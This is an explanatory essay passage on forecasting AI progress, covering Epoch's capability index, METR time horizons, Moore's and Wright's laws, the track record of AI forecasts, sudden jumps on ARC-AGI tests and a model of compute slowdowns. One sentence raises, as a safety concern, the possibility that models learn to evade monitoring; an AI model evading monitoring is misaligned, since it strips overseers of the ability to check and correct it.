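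On the original scale, the best models gained 0.55 points a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this linear trend for three years gives a score of 4.4 in October 2028, compared with GPT-5's 2.65.

The index rises linearly and the time horizon exponentially, but the two trends are compatible because the index tracks the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). Each extra tenth of a point on the index goes with a horizon about 1.45 times as long. Ho and colleagues convert the 2028 score into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A modest error in the index therefore becomes a large error in the horizon.

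Saturation makes the index less reliable when scores are close to 0 or 100 per cent. With α = 1, going from 50 to 60 per cent on a test takes 0.41 points of capability, and going from 98 to 99 per cent takes 0.70. One wrongly marked question in a hundred can therefore change a model's estimated capability more near 100 per cent than a real improvement does near 50. When every model scores close to zero on a new test, it is hard to estimate the test's difficulty from the scores, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are too high. Epoch therefore has to keep adding tests that are hard enough to separate the best models but easy enough that some model gets a decent score.

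A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on a test with images. Google's models showed the opposite pattern.

### How far a trend can be extended

Engineers have long forecast the pace of technological progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a figure he later revised to every two years. Economists now use *Moore's law* to describe any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law* is older and relates cost to the total number of units built. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of that total.

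If cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law, with a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling, gives a fall of 10.6 per cent a year, and both it and Moore's law fit the data equally well. If growth then slows so that cumulative production doubles only every four years, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 10.6 per cent a year, but Wright's law predicts 5.4 per cent. For AI, the equivalent question is whether progress depends on the passage of time or on investment in computing.

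J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested Moore's law on 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). For many points in the past, they forecast each technology's cost using only data from the few years before, then compared the forecast with the actual cost. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock with variance σ².

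A forecaster who looks τ years ahead makes two kinds of error. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of τσ². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past changes, which gives an estimate with variance σ²/m. Repeating that mistake for τ years multiplies its variance by τ², so the total is

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, the variance of the forecast error is 1.2σ² one year ahead and 10σ² five years ahead, so the standard deviation grows 2.9 times, from 1.10σ to 3.16σ. Half the variance in the five-year forecast comes from not knowing the drift. Farmer and Lafond found that errors for very different technologies followed the same pattern when scaled by each technology's σ. Their full model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, which makes the errors larger.

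ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives doubling times for time horizons of around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In natural logarithms, these are growth rates of 1.20, 1.37 and 1.87 a year, and their standard deviation of about 0.35 is a rough value for σ. With m = 5, 95 per cent of one-year forecasts of the horizon would then be correct to within a factor of about 2.1, and 95 per cent of five-year forecasts to within a factor of about 9. Three growth rates are too few to estimate σ reliably, so the real intervals should be wider.

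The choice of period matters even more over five years. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 640, while one of 131 days multiplies it by nearly 16,000. The formula can't determine whether the causes of the recent speed-up will last, so forecasters have to judge that when they choose which past years to include.

A good fit does not show that growth will continue. METR prefers an exponential curve because straight lines fit its data badly and it has seen no slowdown. But it points out that a curve that later levels off also looks exponential at first, and that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

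### The record of AI forecasts

Panels of forecasters have usually underestimated AI test scores. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on four tests for June 2022. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. They also underestimated scores on a broad test of knowledge, though by much less, and overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

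In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and AI experts when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One event can't prove that an 8.6 per cent forecast was wrong, but both groups also gave low probabilities to the results AI achieved on several other tests.

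Experts' long-range forecasts have moved toward earlier dates. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the combined forecast for the same question was 2047. If forecasters were using the available information well, a 13-year revision in a single year should be rare.

People who expected AI to speed up its own development have often made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85 per cent by that summer. Readers commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted in August that the best score had risen from about 64 to about 75 per cent, roughly half the predicted gain. One of them also took the scenario's faster growth curve to imply a time horizon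 of four hours at 80 per cent success by the end of the year, though GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes. Greenblatt had taken seriously some arguments that a time horizon of eight hours at 50 per cent success might arrive by August 2025. Progress that year was about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but much slower than those arguments implied.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Faisal reports a working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. The January median was too low, and the revised guess may be too high, though METR's new tasks make the comparison loose.

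Bengio and colleagues projected in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 that agents could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if trends continued. Opus 4.5 had done this on METR's tasks at 50 per cent success before the report came out, but the case is less clear at 80 per cent. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the task length agents can manage at 80 per cent success has stayed a roughly constant fraction of the length at 50 per cent. If GPT-5's ratio still holds, 40 hours at 50 per cent corresponds to about seven hours at 80 per cent, so the projection came true early. However, OpenAI's agents finished only 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, so the report's date was not too cautious for that kind of work.

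Scores have changed most suddenly on the ARC-AGI tests, whose designers look for problems that are easy for people and hard for models. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

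ARC-AGI-3 tests models in small interactive worlds without telling them the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Extrapolating from the scores at launch would not have predicted this rise.

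Forecasting errors are systematic, but their direction depends on the forecaster and the subject. Panels have mostly underestimated test scores. One likely reason is that forecasting questions need well-defined, automatically scored tests, which are the kind developers can train on. Scenarios built on a feedback loop have overestimated progress, at least for 2025, and so have people who treat test results as a measure of ordinary work. Moving every forecast date earlier would therefore make some of these errors worse.

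### Smooth totals and sudden particulars

The score on one test can jump from 1 to 79 per cent while overall capability rises steadily. In the formula behind the Epoch index, that jump requires a gain of 5.9/α points of capability. If α is 10, meaning that the questions are nearly all equally hard, the jump takes just over a year at the usual rate of progress. Scores on such a narrow test stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. If α is 2, the jump takes more than five years.

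Averaging across tests hides many of these jumps. Suppose yearly gains on each of 38 tests have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the gains are independent, the average gain has a standard deviation of 20/√38, or 3.2 points. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, because all benefit from the same new models, the standard deviation of the average is 11.3 points. An index is therefore smoother than the individual tests, but adding more tests cannot remove shocks that affect them all.

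The same contrast appears in a long evolution experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from the same ancestor. His laboratory has moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth every day since. The researchers regularly freeze samples, so they can make a later generation compete against the ancestor and measure how much faster it grows. Fitness rose along similar curves in all the populations, quickly at first and then more slowly, to about 1.7 times the ancestor's after 50,000 generations. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted the next 30,000 well.

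Nobody could have predicted the biggest change from that curve. The broth had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it and grew much denser. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) thawed samples from earlier generations of that population and let them evolve again. Bacteria from later samples were more likely to evolve citrate use a second time, which suggests that an earlier mutation with no conspicuous effect had made this change more likely.

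Reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in a similar way. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The method needed a pretrained model good enough to solve some problems by chance, much as citrate use needed the earlier mutation. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's best score rose only from 1.60 to 1.77 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then to 2.28 in the seven months to the full release of o1. The later rise equalled about eleven months of average progress. A forecast that extended the long-run trend would have been roughly right about total progress by the end of 2024, but would not have predicted that a new kind of training would supply most of it.

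Unlike the eleven bacterial populations that could not copy the citrate users, AI laboratories can copy one another's methods. DeepSeek, for example, published its own reasoning model in January 2025. Once any laboratory has found a method, its rivals' progress therefore becomes easier to predict. Total progress is also steadier because developers move money from methods that have stopped producing gains to ones that still do. For safety, though, specific capabilities can matter more than the total. A regulator with a correct forecast of next year's index would still not know whether models will have learned to evade monitoring.

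### If growth in computing slows

Trends can also fail because their cause runs out. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. They assume that algorithms improve according to the formula economists use for self-improving research, except that the research input is the compute spent on experiments, and researchers' labour does not limit progress.

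If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate, where λ/β is the returns parameter from that formula. With training and experimental compute growing together at a rate g,

growth of the horizon = ε(1 + λ/β)g,

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute alone rises by 1 per cent. Between 2019 and 2025 both compute and the horizon grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon. This is Wright's law in another form, with compute in place of aeroplanes.

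Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. After they adjusted for how well each model divided its compute between model size and training text, a single slope of about 0.45 explained 95 per cent of the variation within each group. At that slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other tests, and the curve bends slightly downwards at the top.

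One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that operations per dollar keep growing at the past rate. Under these assumptions, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2028 and every fourteen months afterwards. A milestone two doublings away at that point comes 14 months later than it would have at the original pace, and one six doublings away comes 42 months later. Milestones that models reach before the slowdown are not delayed.

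Some of the model's assumptions matter much more than others. When Whitfill and colleagues add a growing number of human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. When they let ε fall as compute rises, as the bend in their data suggests, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success grows from two years to seven. The model also assumes that extra labour of any kind adds nothing without more compute, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers. If AI labour can make up for scarce chips, the delays would be shorter or might not occur.

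Evidence since the paper was published has already weakened its starting point. METR's newer figures show that horizons have grown about one and a half times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period, on a logarithmic scale, but growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Better training methods, especially reasoning training, probably lengthened the horizon that models reach with a given amount of compute. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, models would need about two doublings to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That would take until the middle of 2027 at the recent pace and until early 2028 at the old one, so models may pass the one-month mark before the projected slowdown begins.

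A slowdown would then mainly delay longer horizons and higher success rates. When it would happen is also uncertain, because OpenAI's spending plans depend on revenue and investors, and nobody has forecast either as well as Farmer and Lafond's method has forecast the cost of solar panels.
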